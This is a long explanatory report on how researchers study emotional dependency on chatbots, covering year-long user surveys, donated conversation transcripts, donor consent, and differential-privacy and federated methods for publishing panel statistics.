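Surveys can follow people for a year without assigning them to anything that might harm them. Researchers recruit people who already use chatbots, ask about their lives, and ask again months later. In 2026, two teams published year-long surveys that link social use of chatbots to slightly worse outcomes, though neither proves that chatbots caused them. Other teams have asked users to donate their conversations. These records can show a habit forming day by day, but they expose far more about the people who provide them than survey answers do.

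### A year with Character.AI users

*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 American adults who used Character.AI, a service where people chat with invented characters such as friends, therapists and romantic partners. About 12 months later, 439 of them answered a second survey. Both surveys covered well-being and three kinds of engagement: how intensely people used the chatbots, whether they used them for companionship, and how freely they confided in them.

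Engagement tended to persist. People whose use was one standard deviation more intense than average in the first survey were still about 0.43 standard deviations above average in the second, after adjusting for other differences. Intense early use also predicted more companionship and more confiding a year later, even among people who started at the same level of each. This is consistent with some users gradually forming a closer relationship than they intended.

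Continued use is only weak evidence of dependency, because people also keep up hobbies that they could easily drop. The intensity questionnaire covers whether people would be sorry to lose the chatbots, but not whether they have tried to use them less. By the second survey, 108 of the 439 had stopped using them. Half of the original participants had used Character.AI for more than a year before the study began, so their habits may already have formed by then.

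The link with lower well-being was small and indirect. People who began with more intense use tended to have more intense use later (coefficient 0.42), and later intensity was associated with slightly lower well-being (−0.08), after adjusting for well-being at the start. Multiplying the two coefficients gives about −0.03, which means that, by this route, someone who began one standard deviation above average in intensity would end the year about 0.03 standard deviations lower in well-being. The figure for confiding was −0.02. For companionship, it was −0.02 when the researchers classified people's own descriptions of their chatbots, but smaller and not statistically significant when they used people's stated purposes.

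The study also found some evidence that chatbots replace time with other people. Participants who were more engaged with chatbots in the second survey spent less time with others in person, and those who spent less time with others had lower well-being. But Zhang and colleagues measured time in person only once, so they could not tell whether it had fallen.

Two surveys are too few to establish which change came first. If a woman's closest friend moves away eight months into the study, she may be unhappier and talking to a chatbot more by the second survey. Her answers would then look like those of someone whose chatbot use had driven a friend away. The researchers tested this weakness by replacing people's later engagement with simulated values from between the two surveys. Higher engagement was still linked to lower well-being, but the link weakened as the simulated values moved closer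 to the first survey. That could mean unhappiness drives people to chatbots, or that chatbot use has only short-lived effects. Monthly surveys would help separate these explanations, although an illness could still cause both the unhappiness and the extra chatbot use.

### Correcting for people who left

The study lost 63 percent of its participants, mostly because they had left Prolific, the website that pays people to take part in research. About 60 percent of the original group were no longer active there. Of the roughly 480 people who remained, more than 90 percent answered. The researchers had collected no names or other identifying information, which protected participants but left no way to reach those who had closed or abandoned their Prolific accounts.

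Each additional standard deviation of initial intensity of use lowered the odds of returning for the second survey by about 37 percent, and each additional standard deviation of well-being lowered them by about 27 percent. The second survey therefore underrepresented heavy users and happy people.

Zhang and colleagues used a Heckman correction, which tries to account for unmeasured differences between people who return and people who leave. It first estimates each person's chance of returning from their answers to the first survey and their record on Prolific. For everyone who returned, it then calculates

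λ = φ(z) / Φ(z)

where z is the person's score in the first step, Φ(z) is their estimated chance of returning, and φ(z) is the height of the standard normal curve at z. Someone with a 90 percent chance of returning has a λ of about 0.2, while someone with a 10 percent chance has a λ of about 1.8. A person who returns against the odds probably has some unmeasured trait, such as unusual persistence, that might also affect their well-being. Including λ in the main analysis lets the model estimate that effect and remove it.

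The correction works best with a variable that affects whether people return but has no direct effect on the outcome. Here, that variable is the number of tasks a person had completed on Prolific. It strongly predicted who came back, but it may also be related to well-being, since people who do many online tasks may be short of money or spend more time alone. The correction also relies on assumptions about the people who left and were no longer observed. If those who became both happier and more engaged during the year were especially likely to leave, the remaining participants could show a false link between engagement and unhappiness, and the correction might not remove all of it.

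### Loneliness and chatbot use over four surveys

A study with more surveys gives better evidence about the order of events. Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, surveyed adults in the United Kingdom, the United States, Canada and Australia four times, four months apart. According to Hedrih (2026), in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*, 2,149 people answered at least one survey and 979 answered all four. In each survey, 26 to 30 percent reported using chatbots for social purposes, which included advice on life decisions as well as companionship.

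People who felt more emotionally isolated tended to use chatbots socially more often four months later. Increased use, in turn, tended to precede greater isolation another four months later. The researchers also asked about events such as breakups and relocations, which might otherwise have explained the pattern.

However, the finding that chatbot use predicted loneliness relied on a single question about emotional isolation. On a broader measure of social connection, people who felt less connected later used chatbots more, but chatbot use did not predict a significant loss of connection. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, Elizabeth Dunn suggests that social connection is part of a more stable self-image, which chatbot use would change only subtly. That is plausible, but Folk and Dunn also describe their analysis as exploratory, so the isolation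 result could be due to chance. The French trial makes that result more believable, because it assigned participants at random and found that personal conversations with AI increased loneliness.

Neither year-long survey measured whether people had tried and failed to cut back. Future surveys could easily add that question, and a leak of the answers would reveal much less than a leak of conversations.

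### How people donate their conversations

In data donation, users obtain a copy of their own records and give it to researchers. ChatGPT has an export button, and the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to a copy of their personal data. For *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026), 300 people donated their ChatGPT conversations this way. An export can also contain the user's name, phone number, email address and uploaded files, but participants could choose whether to donate those.

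Donated chat histories let researchers studying dependency look back to the weeks before a participant began confiding in a chatbot, because the record already exists when the study begins. OpenAI, by contrast, began tracking people only after they had become heavy users. In *From Retrieval to Synthesis*, Ammari, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected a year of ChatGPT histories from 36 students and found that activity dropped during spring break, summer and the winter holidays. A student who kept confiding in ChatGPT every night of the holidays would stand out in these records.

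Donation can also cover several companies' products. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) drew on 171,264 conversations that 613 users donated from ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek. If a dependent user moves from one chatbot to another, they could appear to have recovered in the first company's records, but histories donated from both would show the switch. However, people may delete conversations before exporting them, and someone who closed an account long ago may have nothing left to donate.

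### What transcripts reveal

Transcripts can reveal emotional use that survey answers miss. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,131 Character.AI users for *The Rise of AI Companions*, and 237 of them donated conversations for an extra $20. A Stanford article about the research, *AI companions may worsen loneliness for vulnerable users* (2026), gives an earlier count of 244 donors. The researchers checked three kinds of evidence for signs of companionship.

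| Evidence | What counted as companionship | Share of people |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice answer | Choosing it as the main use | 11.8% of those surveyed |
| Description in the person's own words | Terms such as "friend" or "romantic partner" | 51.0% of those surveyed |
| Donated conversations | At least one companionship conversation | 92.9% of donors |

Someone who mainly enjoys adventure stories but once asked a character for comfort after failing an exam would count only in the last row, so these percentages do not show that most people hid their real motives. The paper also gives a figure of 47.8 percent for people who chose a different main use, which is hard to reconcile with 92.9 percent of all donors. Even so, a researcher who asked only about main use would miss a great deal of emotional conversation.

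Romantic roleplay appeared in 68 percent of donated sessions, so a statement like "I can't live without you" may be a character's line rather than the user's own feeling. Donors were also more willing to confide in chatbots, and had lower well-being, than people who kept their conversations private. In the full survey, people who used chatbots more intensely tended to have higher well-being, while those who used them for companionship tended to have lower well-being, so intensity alone would be a poor warning sign.

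To screen out fiction, Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026) removed 41 transcripts that consisted only of roleplay from the data for *From Reliance to Overreliance*, leaving 114 transcripts from 110 users of Character.AI and Replika. They looked for 14 behaviors that they associate with emotional overreliance, meaning reliance that is compulsive or exclusive or that reduces a person's autonomy. They found at least one of these behaviors in 63.2 percent of the transcripts, and 10.5 percent contained evidence that the relationship with the chatbot had harmed the user.

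The 63.2 percent figure does not estimate how common dependency is, because the most widespread behavior was treating the chatbot as a genuine companion, which could mean asking a character about its life as a spy. Statements that a user had no need to talk to other people appeared in only five transcripts, and compulsive returning appeared in one. Five transcripts contained 61 percent of all the messages with any of the 14 behaviors, a concentration similar to the one OpenAI found among its heavy users.

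The dates of people's conversations would show whether they keep coming back, even if they seldom say so. But only 63 of the original 130 donors had provided files with usable dates, and half of those files covered less than about two and a half hours. Although donation can reveal years of someone's behavior, these donors mostly supplied short excerpts.

The excerpts did contain feelings that a questionnaire might not ask about. One person had not realized how lonely they were until they talked to a chatbot. Another felt guilty for not spending more time with it, and a third was sad to be confiding in an AI because there seemed to be no one else. Nguyen and colleagues also found that no single behavior consistently led to harm, so it makes sense to read the surrounding conversation before deciding that someone is dependent.

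*RealCompanion* (Behnam, Huang and colleagues, 2026) contains much longer records, but of only ten people. They exchanged 27,218 messages with an AI companion over periods of up to 120 days, and the messages were taken from the app's database with their consent. The ten people were active for a combined 430 days. One of them wrote to the companion on all 111 days of their record, and a random sample of conversations would not reveal this daily use.

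The collection tests how well AI systems understand a person over time, so it does not establish whether daily use harmed anyone. In a random sample, only 3.4 percent of users' messages depended on something outside the current thread, but in those cases the relevant earlier message was typically more than 2,000 messages back. When AI systems described the participants, they tended to infer more than the participants had revealed. A system that labels someone dependent after processing months of conversations could make the same mistake.

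### What donors give away

Rewriting a long chat history may not make it anonymous. Behnam and colleagues had every message rewritten and identifiers replaced with consistent substitutes, but they preserved what each person said and why. A sister might still recognize her brother's account of a family argument. The release also includes profiles of what participants said about themselves and how they think and feel. Once other people have downloaded these files, nobody can reliably withdraw them.

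Donors also reveal things about people who never agreed to take part. The transcripts in Nguyen and colleagues' study describe a wife's affair, a stepfather who ignored family boundaries, and problems in several romantic relationships. Researchers could reduce this exposure by using software to replace these passages with labels such as "conflict with a partner" before anyone reads them.

Conversations are safest when they are redacted before leaving the donor's computer. For *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026), a program on participants' computers removed names, email addresses and other personal information from their ChatGPT histories before upload. The Stanford team's browser tool went further and let Character.AI users review their conversations and remove whatever they wanted. But donors might remove the conversations that best show dependency, such as one in which they begged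 a chatbot not to leave. Researchers could set the tool to record how many messages each donor removed, but not their contents.

Participants can also analyze their own data and share only the result. In *GPTFootprint* (2025), a study of the environmental effects of chatbots, people uploaded their ChatGPT histories to a private online notebook that counted their queries, and reported only the totals to the researchers. A similar program could count the nights each month when someone sought comfort from a chatbot, but the researchers would have no transcripts to check whether it had identified those nights correctly.

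When researchers need the text, they can limit where it goes. Nguyen and colleagues used only AI models running on their own systems. The Stanford team used a model on its own server to summarize conversations, then used OpenAI's GPT-4o to classify the summaries. Summaries reveal less than transcripts, but the attack on a copy of Anthropic's tool showed that they can still contain a diagnosis.

Another compromise is a secure research environment, where approved researchers analyze the data on a controlled computer system, cannot download it, and must have their results checked before taking them out. This could let outside experts compare a model's labels with the original conversations, which Anthropic's partners at Stanford, Oxford and METR could not do. These controls make copying difficult, but they do not prevent researchers from recognizing someone they know or a court from demanding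 the records.

### Later uses and withdrawal

People who donate a history for one study may not expect researchers to use it in another. For *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (2026), researchers recontacted 767 people who had earlier donated their ChatGPT histories. They linked these histories to participants' records on Prolific to study how often people used AI in paid research tasks. The invitation did not say that people were being contacted because of their earlier donation. The new consent form said that a coded identifier might connect responses to "prior research records" but did not name the ChatGPT histories.

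A university ethics board approved the study, and the researchers had a reasonable scientific reason to tell donors little, because people who had used AI on paid tasks might otherwise have stayed away. But many donors would probably want to know that their conversations could become evidence of how they had earned money. Someone who donated a history for research on homework might also object if another team used it to judge whether they were emotionally dependent. Reusing histories means fewer people have to expose their conversations, but researchers should ask donors for consent again when the new purpose is much more sensitive than the original one.

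Letting donors withdraw their data can conflict with keeping them anonymous. Ammari and colleagues anonymized the students' histories before analyzing them, which makes donors harder to identify. But if researchers keep no link between a file and its donor, they cannot delete the history of someone who changes their mind, or match a history to a later survey.

In a long study, a separate organization could hold the list that connects names to participant codes without giving it to the researchers. That organization could also send out the surveys and arrange for the deletion of someone's records on request. Participants should be able to stop sharing new data and choose whether to delete what they have already shared. They should also know early on that researchers cannot remove their data from published results.

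Researchers need to renew consent even if the study's purpose stays the same, because participants' conversations may become more personal. Someone might join while using a chatbot for recipes and a year later be telling it about a failing marriage. A short reminder every few months, listing what the study collects and offering the option to pause, would let people reconsider.

### A standing group of volunteers

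A company could recruit a standing cohort, a group of users who agree to take part for a year or longer, and combine their answers to regular surveys with their usage records. Anthropic already has some of the necessary permissions for users who complete sessions with Anthropic Interviewer, its research survey tool. Under the terms for sessions since March 23, 2026, Anthropic may combine a person's answers with aggregated summaries of their Claude usage. If someone takes part in more than one study, Anthropic may also analyze their answers together to see how their perspectives change.

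These terms would allow Anthropic to ask someone about emotional reliance in March and again in September. Monthly usage summaries could show a person's habit growing if each covered only that person's use, but not if they combined a thousand people's. The terms also let Anthropic staff with a need to know see participants' answers, and let the company share data with outside researchers or journalists, subject to the choices participants make during the session. For questions about dependency, participants should be able to choose separately whether to allow each of these uses, because someone may be happy to help a university but not want a journalist to read about their loneliness.

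A cohort study of emotional dependency would start with a random sample of new accounts, so that researchers could measure people before a habit formed. Each month, participants would answer a few questions, including whether they had tried to cut back and whether they were seeing friends less. With their permission, the company would add simple monthly measures, such as the number of days each participant sought emotional support from the chatbot. The company would not need to give researchers the conversations, though participants could choose to donate some.

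The study should contact people by email or text message, since an invitation inside the chatbot would miss people who have quit. An outside research group should hold the survey answers so the chatbot company never learns which users say they cannot stop. Participants would also need a promise that nothing they report will change how their chatbot behaves. Otherwise, the people most attached to an AI companion would have good reason to refuse, or to hide how much it means to them.

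## Differentially private panels

Whoever holds the records of a standing cohort of volunteers will want to publish results. Differential privacy can protect each participant's entire history in those results, not only single conversations as in URANIA. The holder reduces each history to one number, adds up the numbers, and publishes the total with random noise. If the question is chosen in advance, a panel of 10,000 people can answer it accurately under strong protection. But if the holder publishes a new count every week or explores the data freely, the noise can hide the emotionally dependent users the study is about.

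### Turning a history into one number

Suppose a company has 10,000 users, and each week its classifier flags about 2 percent of them, or 200 people, for possible dependency. After a year, each user has 52 yes-or-no results. The company assigns each user a 1 if the classifier flagged them in more weeks of the second half of the year than of the first, and a 0 otherwise. The sum is the number of users who were flagged more often in the second half.

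The noise has to be large enough to hide any one person's effect on the result. Sensitivity is the largest effect that a person can have:

Δ = max |f(D) − f(D′)|

Here f is the calculation, and D and D′ are any two datasets that differ by everything one person contributed. If f counts the users whose flags rose, Δ is 1 no matter how much any one person uses the chatbot.

The Laplace mechanism publishes f(D) + Z, where Z is a random number with the probability density

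p(z) = (1/2b) × e^(−|z|/b), with b = Δ/ε

Shifting this curve sideways by Δ changes its height at any point by a factor of at most e^ε, the limit that differential privacy sets. The noise has a standard deviation of √2 × b, or about 1.4 users when ε = 1.

So protecting privacy barely reduces this count's accuracy, and the definition of "rose" matters far more. If a classifier flagged 2 percent of users at random every week, about 2,700 of the 10,000 users would have more flagged weeks in the second half than in the first. If the company counted only users with at least five more flagged weeks, random flags would produce about one such user. The company could also publish the number of users whose flagged weeks fell by five or more. Nobody can be in both groups, so the second count would use no extra privacy budget.

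### A budget for 52 weeks

Each further result about the same people usually uses more of the privacy budget. Under basic composition, the budgets of separate results add up to ε₁ + ε₂ + …, so a company that wants a total of 1 for the year must divide it among everything it publishes.

| What the company publishes | Budget for each figure | Standard deviation of the noise |
|---|---|---|
| One planned count | 1 | 1.4 users |
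| 12 monthly counts | 1/12 | 17 users |
| 52 weekly counts | 1/52 | 74 users |
| Answers to 200 separate questions | 1/200 | 283 users |

The noise added for privacy would make the published weekly count of flagged users wrong by more than 150 about one week in 20, so a real rise from 200 to 300 could easily go unnoticed. Even without noise, weekly counts could not show whether the same people stay flagged.

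With 200 questions, the noise is typically larger than the flagged group. Nearly one in five answers about a group of 200 people would be negative. Dong, Luo and Yi show in *Continual Observation under User-level Differential Privacy* that splitting a budget evenly over time can be less accurate than always answering zero.

The company can add less noise if it accepts a one-in-a-million chance that the privacy guarantee fails. It can then use Gaussian noise, which grows with the square root of the number of results. The standard deviation would be below 40 users for weekly counts and below 80 for 200 questions, which is still a lot for a group of 200 users.

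Size helps much more, because the noise does not grow with the number of users. On a platform with a million users, the classifier would flag 20,000 people a week, and an error of 74 would hardly matter. A company as large as OpenAI therefore cannot reasonably cite privacy noise as a reason to withhold weekly totals. The noise is a serious problem for a small panel of volunteers, or for a rare condition within it. If 0.15 percent of a 10,000-person panel are strongly attached to a chatbot, that is about 15 people, and one planned count could still detect them. Splitting that count among ten age groups would leave one or two people in each, with a typical error just as large.

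The privacy budget also has to last as long as the panel. Five years at ε = 1 per year add up to ε = 5, which is weak protection. The company could recruit a new cohort every year to keep each person's total at 1, but then it could not follow anyone for longer than a year. If the company can identify accounts but not people, someone with two accounts gets half the protection.

### Running totals and the binary tree

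*Lower Bounds for Differential Privacy Under Continual Observation and Online Threshold Queries* (2024) notes that most industrial uses of differential privacy collect and combine users' data repeatedly, for example every day. Dwork, Naor and colleagues began the study of how to keep updating published figures under differential privacy, also called continual release, in *Differential Privacy Under Continual Observation* (2010). Their guarantee covers the whole sequence of published results.

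Suppose the company wants to report every week how many people the classifier has flagged in at least six weeks so far. The count can only grow, and each person joins it once at most. A binary tree keeps the noise down as follows:

1. The company groups the weeks into blocks of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 weeks.
2. When a block ends, the company counts the people who reached their sixth flagged week during it, and adds noise to that count once.
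3. To publish a running total, it adds together the fewest blocks that cover the period. For week 52, these are weeks 1–32, 33–48 and 49–52.

A person who reaches the sixth flagged week affects at most six blocks, one of each size. With a total ε of 1, each block needs noise with a standard deviation of about 8.5 users. The total for week 52 combines three blocks, so its error is about 15 users. No week's total combines more than five blocks, which would give an error of about 19 users. Adding noise to each of the 52 totals separately would give each an error of about 74 users.

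Over a single year, an even simpler method is more accurate. Each week, the company can publish the number of people who newly reached six flagged weeks, with noise of 1.4 users, and let readers add up the figures. After 52 weeks, the total would have an error of about 10 users. But this error grows with the square root of time, so the tree eventually becomes more accurate. After ten years of daily figures, the simple method would have an error of about 85 users and the tree at most 56.

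In *Continual Mean Estimation Under User-Level Privacy* (2022), George, Ramesh and colleagues give a general bound. After t of T periods, the tree's error is, with probability at least 1 − β, at most on the order of

(1/ε) × log T × √(log t) × ln(1/β)

Doubling the length of the study adds only one more layer of blocks. No private method that publishes every running total can do much better, because its error must grow at least as fast as log T.

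Other questions are much harder to answer repeatedly, such as which of many totals is largest. *The Price of Differential Privacy under Continual Observation* (Jain, Raskhodnikova and colleagues, 2022) shows that, with enough totals to compare, the unavoidable error in answering this continually is larger than for a single report by a factor that grows roughly with the cube root of the length of the data. A company that wants to announce the most common warning sign every week would face this problem.

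### Protecting one event or a whole person

The tree protects a person's whole history in this example only because each person enters the count once. Dwork and colleagues used the example of a website where people checked whether they had swine flu symptoms. The researchers expected each person to visit once or a few times, so they considered it enough to hide a single visit. They call this event-level privacy, as opposed to user-level privacy, which protects a person's whole history.

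Like conversation-level protection, event-level privacy is weakest for the people who return most. Suppose the company instead publishes a running total of all flagged weeks, with ε = 1 for each flag. For a woman whom the classifier flags in 40 weeks, the guarantee weakens to ε = 40. An outsider might not be able to tell whether she was flagged in a particular week but could still learn that she was flagged for much of the year. To guarantee every user ε = 1 for the whole year, the company would need 52 times as much noise, since the classifier could flag someone every week.

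It is also harder to publish how many people are dependent now than how many have ever reached some threshold, since people recover and relapse. *Counting Distinct Elements in the Turnstile Model with Differential Privacy* (2023) presents a method whose error depends on how often a person's status may change. If w is the maximum number of changes, T the number of time steps and ρ a privacy budget suited to Gaussian noise, the error is on the order of

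√(w × log T + log³ T) / √ρ

To guarantee privacy, the method treats anyone who exceeds w changes as absent from then on. With a limit of four changes, it would count someone's first two periods of dependency and leave out the third. It would therefore drop people who repeatedly try to quit and fail, a pattern close to the definition of dependency.

The publisher can also update the figure less often. *Skirting Additive Error Barriers for Private Turnstile Streams* (2026) describes a technique that recalculates a count only occasionally and repeats the last figure in between. In the 10,000-user example, updating monthly instead of weekly would cut the noise from 74 users to 17. Dependency builds over months, so researchers would lose little by waiting.

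### Artificial people with growing histories

A company could also publish a synthetic panel of artificial people whose records grow by one entry each period. Analysts can study the panel as often as they like without using more of the privacy budget, because calculations on an already private result reveal nothing more about the real people. *Continual Release of Differentially Private Synthetic Data from Longitudinal Data Collections* (Bun, Gaboardi and colleagues, 2024) presents two algorithms for producing such panels with user-level protection. The US Census Bureau supported the research.

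Creating a new set of artificial people every month would cause contradictions. For example, the number who had ever had six flagged weeks in a row might fall between May and June, even though a real count of this kind can't fall. Bun and colleagues therefore keep the same artificial people and only extend their records.

Their first algorithm preserves short patterns. With a window of three weeks there are eight possible patterns, from 000 for someone the classifier never flagged to 111 for someone it flagged every week. Each week, the algorithm counts the real people with each pattern and adds noise to the counts. It then adjusts the counts to fit the records it has already published. Suppose 60 artificial people were unflagged in one week and flagged in the next, so their records end in 01. A week later, their records must end in 010 or 011. If the new noisy counts for those patterns are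 40 and 26, the total is 6 too high, so the algorithm subtracts 3 from each and extends 37 records with a 0 and 23 with a 1.

Noise can also push a count below zero, and no dataset can contain a negative number of people. The algorithm avoids this by adding the same number of fake people to every pattern at the start. The number is public, so analysts can subtract the fake people, but they must remember to do so.

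The second algorithm tracks totals over time. Bun and colleagues used it to estimate how many households had been in poverty for at least b of the first t months. For chatbots, it would estimate how many people the classifier had flagged in at least b of the first t weeks. The algorithm runs a separate tree for each value of b and corrects impossible results. For example, the number of people with at least six flagged weeks cannot fall from one week to the next, and it cannot exceed the number who had at least five by the week before. Bun and colleagues proved that these corrections do not increase the worst-case error.

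For n people and T periods, the error in the estimated share of people is roughly proportional to √T/n. No method with this kind of guarantee can do much better, even if it publishes only once at the end.

### Tests on household poverty

Bun and colleagues tested both algorithms on the Survey of Income and Program Participation, a US survey that follows households from month to month. They used data on whether each of 23,374 households was in poverty in each month of 2021. They set ρ to 0.005, which corresponds to an ε of roughly 0.5 with a one-in-a-million chance of failure. This strongly protects a household's entire year of answers.

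For three-month patterns, their formula gives noise with a standard deviation of about 32 households, or 0.14 percent of the sample. The fake households could distort results more than this noise if analysts forgot about them. With these settings and a 5 percent chance of failure, the formula requires about 123 fake households per pattern, or nearly 1,000 in all. A pattern that is true of 1 percent of real households would then appear in about 1.5 percent of the records.

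The second algorithm's estimates of how many households had spent at least three months in poverty matched the real figures when averaged over 1,000 runs. But a company would publish only one run, so the spread matters more than the average. The standard deviation, calculated from the formulas, is at most about 100 households, or 0.4 percent of the sample. That is accurate enough for a common problem such as poverty, but not for a condition that affects 1 person in 700.

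For a chatbot panel of 10,000 people over 52 weeks, with ε = 1 and a one-in-a-million chance of failure, the same formulas give noise with a standard deviation of up to about 180 users in the number flagged in at least six weeks. Most of that noise comes from tracking all 52 possible thresholds. If the company tracked only the six-week threshold, the standard deviation would fall to about 32.

### Questions a synthetic panel cannot answer

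Synthetic records look like real histories, so analysts may trust them for questions that the records cannot be used to answer. When Bun and colleagues used records built from three-period patterns to answer questions about four periods, the error rose substantially. Longer windows become impractical because there are 4,096 possible patterns over 12 weeks and about 4.5 quadrillion over 52. Three-week patterns would show whether long runs of flags were becoming more common, but not whether the people with those runs had been fine in January.

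The second algorithm covers the whole year but loses the order of events for each person. To give some artificial people their sixth flag, it picks at random from those who have five. Its records can show how many people had reached six flagged weeks by June, but not how long it usually takes to get from the first to the sixth, or whether the six weeks came in a row. A researcher who wants to know how quickly dependency develops would have to plan a separate question.

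People who leave are another problem, because Bun and colleagues' method assumes that the same people stay throughout. They deleted every household with a missing month. Doing the same in a chatbot study would remove everyone who quit, including people who recovered by quitting. The company could instead record "no longer using the chatbot" as a third possible answer, which the first algorithm can handle. Three-week windows would then have 27 patterns instead of eight, with noise added to the count for each.

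The privacy proof also assumes that published results do not influence later data. A company might see a rise in March and change its chatbot, which would affect the flags in April. *Separating Oblivious and Adaptive Differential Privacy under Continual Observation* (2026) compares privacy for data fixed in advance with privacy for data that respond to earlier results. Jain and colleagues showed that some methods, including one built from binary trees, remain private in the second case. A company that plans to act on its figures should choose a method proven private in that case.

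### Private estimates of change

Researchers can measure change without classifying anyone as "rising" or "not rising". *Differentially Private Inference for Longitudinal Linear Regression* (Sopa, Avella Medina and Rush, 2026) fits a straight line to each person's measurements and keeps only the slope. Its algorithm searches for a narrow range that contains nearly all the slopes, using noisy counts to halve the range repeatedly. It then averages the slopes within the range and adds noise proportional to the range's width divided by the number of people. The method allows people to start at different levels, which suits dependency scores.

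In simulations with 15 measurements per person, the method's 95 percent confidence intervals contained the true value 89.5 percent of the time with 300 people and 94.7 percent with 1,200. So researchers could use it with a panel of ordinary size, though with a very small panel it would make estimates look more certain than they are.

Sopa and colleagues also tried the method on data from 695 children with asthma. Doctors had measured each child's lung function over repeated visits. An observer who initially considered two versions of one child's record equally likely could use the results to pick the correct one at most 76 percent of the time. In half of 1,000 runs, the private estimate of the average slope was within 1 percent of the ordinary estimate.

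The private method reproduced a comparison between treatments less closely. The groups had 275 and 420 children, and the standard error for the difference in their slopes was more than twice as large with the private method as with the ordinary one. The ordinary estimate was slightly negative, while most of the private ones were positive. Some of that gap probably comes from how the two methods weight children with few visits, and neither method produced convincing evidence of a difference between treatments. A company that tested a safer chatbot on a few hundred users could easily miss a modest benefit under this kind of privacy protection.

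An average slope can also hide a large change in a small group. If 2 percent of users go from no flagged weeks to half their weeks and nobody else changes, the average rises by 1 percentage point, just as it would if every user rose by 1 point. The search for a narrow range makes this worse because, at the settings used in the simulations, it can leave out a few dozen people with extreme slopes, who might be the users whose dependency is growing fastest. For studying dependency, a planned count of people with steep slopes would be better than an average, which is more useful for a change that affects nearly everyone.

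### Limits on heavy users

Counting people keeps sensitivity at 1, but some questions are about amounts. Suppose 9,800 users have 10 emotional conversations each in a year and 200 users have 1,000 each, for a total of 298,000. One person can change that total by 1,000, so at ε = 1 the noise has a standard deviation of about 1,400 conversations. If the company counts at most 50 conversations per person, the standard deviation falls to about 71, but the total falls to 108,000. The cap would therefore introduce an error of 190,000 conversations, more than 100 times the standard deviation of the original noise.

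The best cap on each user's contribution depends on the data, but basing it directly on the heaviest user would reveal something about that person. Dong and colleagues estimate the heaviest user's contribution privately, which keeps the error roughly proportional to that contribution. However, one automated account with 50,000 conversations could then increase the noise for everyone.

A basic way to enforce a cap is to keep each person's first conversations and discard the rest. A user who reached the limit in February would then seem to have stopped using the chatbot for the rest of the year, just as the habit was growing. The company could avoid this by setting a separate cap for each month, though the monthly caps would have to add up to the yearly one.

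George and colleagues' method for publishing running averages withholds new results until enough different people have contributed enough data, so that a few heavy users cannot dominate the averages. It also averages each person's records and pulls extreme averages toward the middle. Under these conditions, more data per person reduces the noise. According to Levy, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Learning with User-Level Privacy*, the error added by privacy protection shrinks with the square root of the number of records per person. Doubling the records per person would therefore cut this error by about 30 percent, while doubling the number of people would roughly halve it.

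But this benefit depends on everyone's records coming from the same distribution, so that people's averages become more alike as data accumulate. In a study of dependency, a few people differ greatly from the rest, and more data would make the difference clearer. A method that pulls their averages toward the middle would understate their dependency.

A newer method reduces the noise in running averages by making it partly cancel out over time. Kalinin, Najar and colleagues (2026), in *Matrix Factorization for Practical Continual Mean Estimation Under User-Level Differential Privacy*, write the calculation of all the averages as a matrix A, split it into two matrices so that A = BC, and publish

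B(CX + Z) = AX + BZ

where X is the data and Z is Gaussian noise. The averages stay the same for any such split, so the researchers look for one that makes the error BZ small. Their split has lower error bounds than earlier ones, but it requires a minimum gap between any two records from the same person. Weekly flags would meet this requirement if the company processed users in the same order each week. With a log of conversations, the system might have to hold back much of what someone wrote during a sleepless night until enough other people had contributed.

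None of these papers tested its method on chatbot histories.

### What the data holder still sees

None of these methods hides anything from the organization that holds the data, which still needs each user's history before it can add noise.

The company can at least store less. To find users whose number of flagged weeks rose by five, it needs only two totals per account, one for each half of the year, and no conversations or weekly flags. It could delete the totals after publishing the count. The totals can still reveal that someone was struggling, but they reveal much less than a year of labeled conversations would.

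Dwork and colleagues proposed a stronger protection called pan-privacy, in which the system's memory is itself differentially private. Someone who broke into the system or subpoenaed its memory would find only noisy information. Their version of the tree protects single events in this way against one intrusion. A counter that withstands k intrusions must have an error of at least about √k.

Protecting the memory is harder when the question concerns a person's whole history, because the system must store something about how far each user has progressed in order to recognize a sixth flagged week. *Keeping a Secret Requires a Good Memory* (2026) proves lower bounds on the memory that user-level methods need for tasks such as counting currently active users. *Differentially Private Space-Efficient Algorithms for Counting Distinct Elements in the Turnstile Model* (2025) reduces the memory needed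 for a similar count. But using less memory does not necessarily protect privacy, since a short list of the most frequently flagged accounts would take up little space and be extremely sensitive.

If an outside research group held the histories, as in the volunteer cohort, participants would still have to trust that group. Adding noise on each person's own device would remove the need for that trust, but it requires far more noise in total.

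## Federated analytics and noise added on the device

Federated analytics computes statistics across many devices or organizations without moving the raw data. In a study of dependency, each user's phone could store the history of their chatbot use, calculate whether they have come to rely more on the chatbot, and send only the result. Researchers could then detect a slow change without any company or research group having to hold anyone's history. But most chatbot companies already store conversations on their own servers, and as of December 2026 no company or research group appears to have published a federated study of emotional dependency.

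### Secure aggregation

Suppose researchers want to know how many of 10,000 volunteers turned to a chatbot for comfort much more often in the second half of a year than in the first. A federated study could work as follows:

1. Each phone counts the nights on which its owner sought comfort and stores the counts locally.
2. At the end of the year, the researchers send every phone the same query. A phone computes 1 if the count rose by at least 20 nights, and 0 otherwise.
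3. The phone disguises its result before sending it. In a common design, each pair of phones agrees on a secret random number, which one phone adds to its result and the other subtracts.
4. The server adds up everything it receives. The random numbers cancel out and leave the total, to which the server adds noise before the researchers see it.

If two phones have results of 1 and 0 and share the secret number 57, the first adds it and the second subtracts it, so they send 58 and −57. The sum is still 1, but the server cannot tell which phone had the 1. Real systems use much larger numbers and extra steps to handle phones that disconnect.

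This disguised addition is called secure aggregation. It still needs the noise, because an exact total can expose someone. A dishonest operator could mix one real phone with thousands of fake ones, subtract the fake results and learn the real one. *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues, 2025) describes a version in which each phone adds a small share of the noise itself, so the server never holds an exact total. The shares add up to about as much noise as a trusted data holder would have added, so the total stays accurate.

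### A federated cohort during the pandemic

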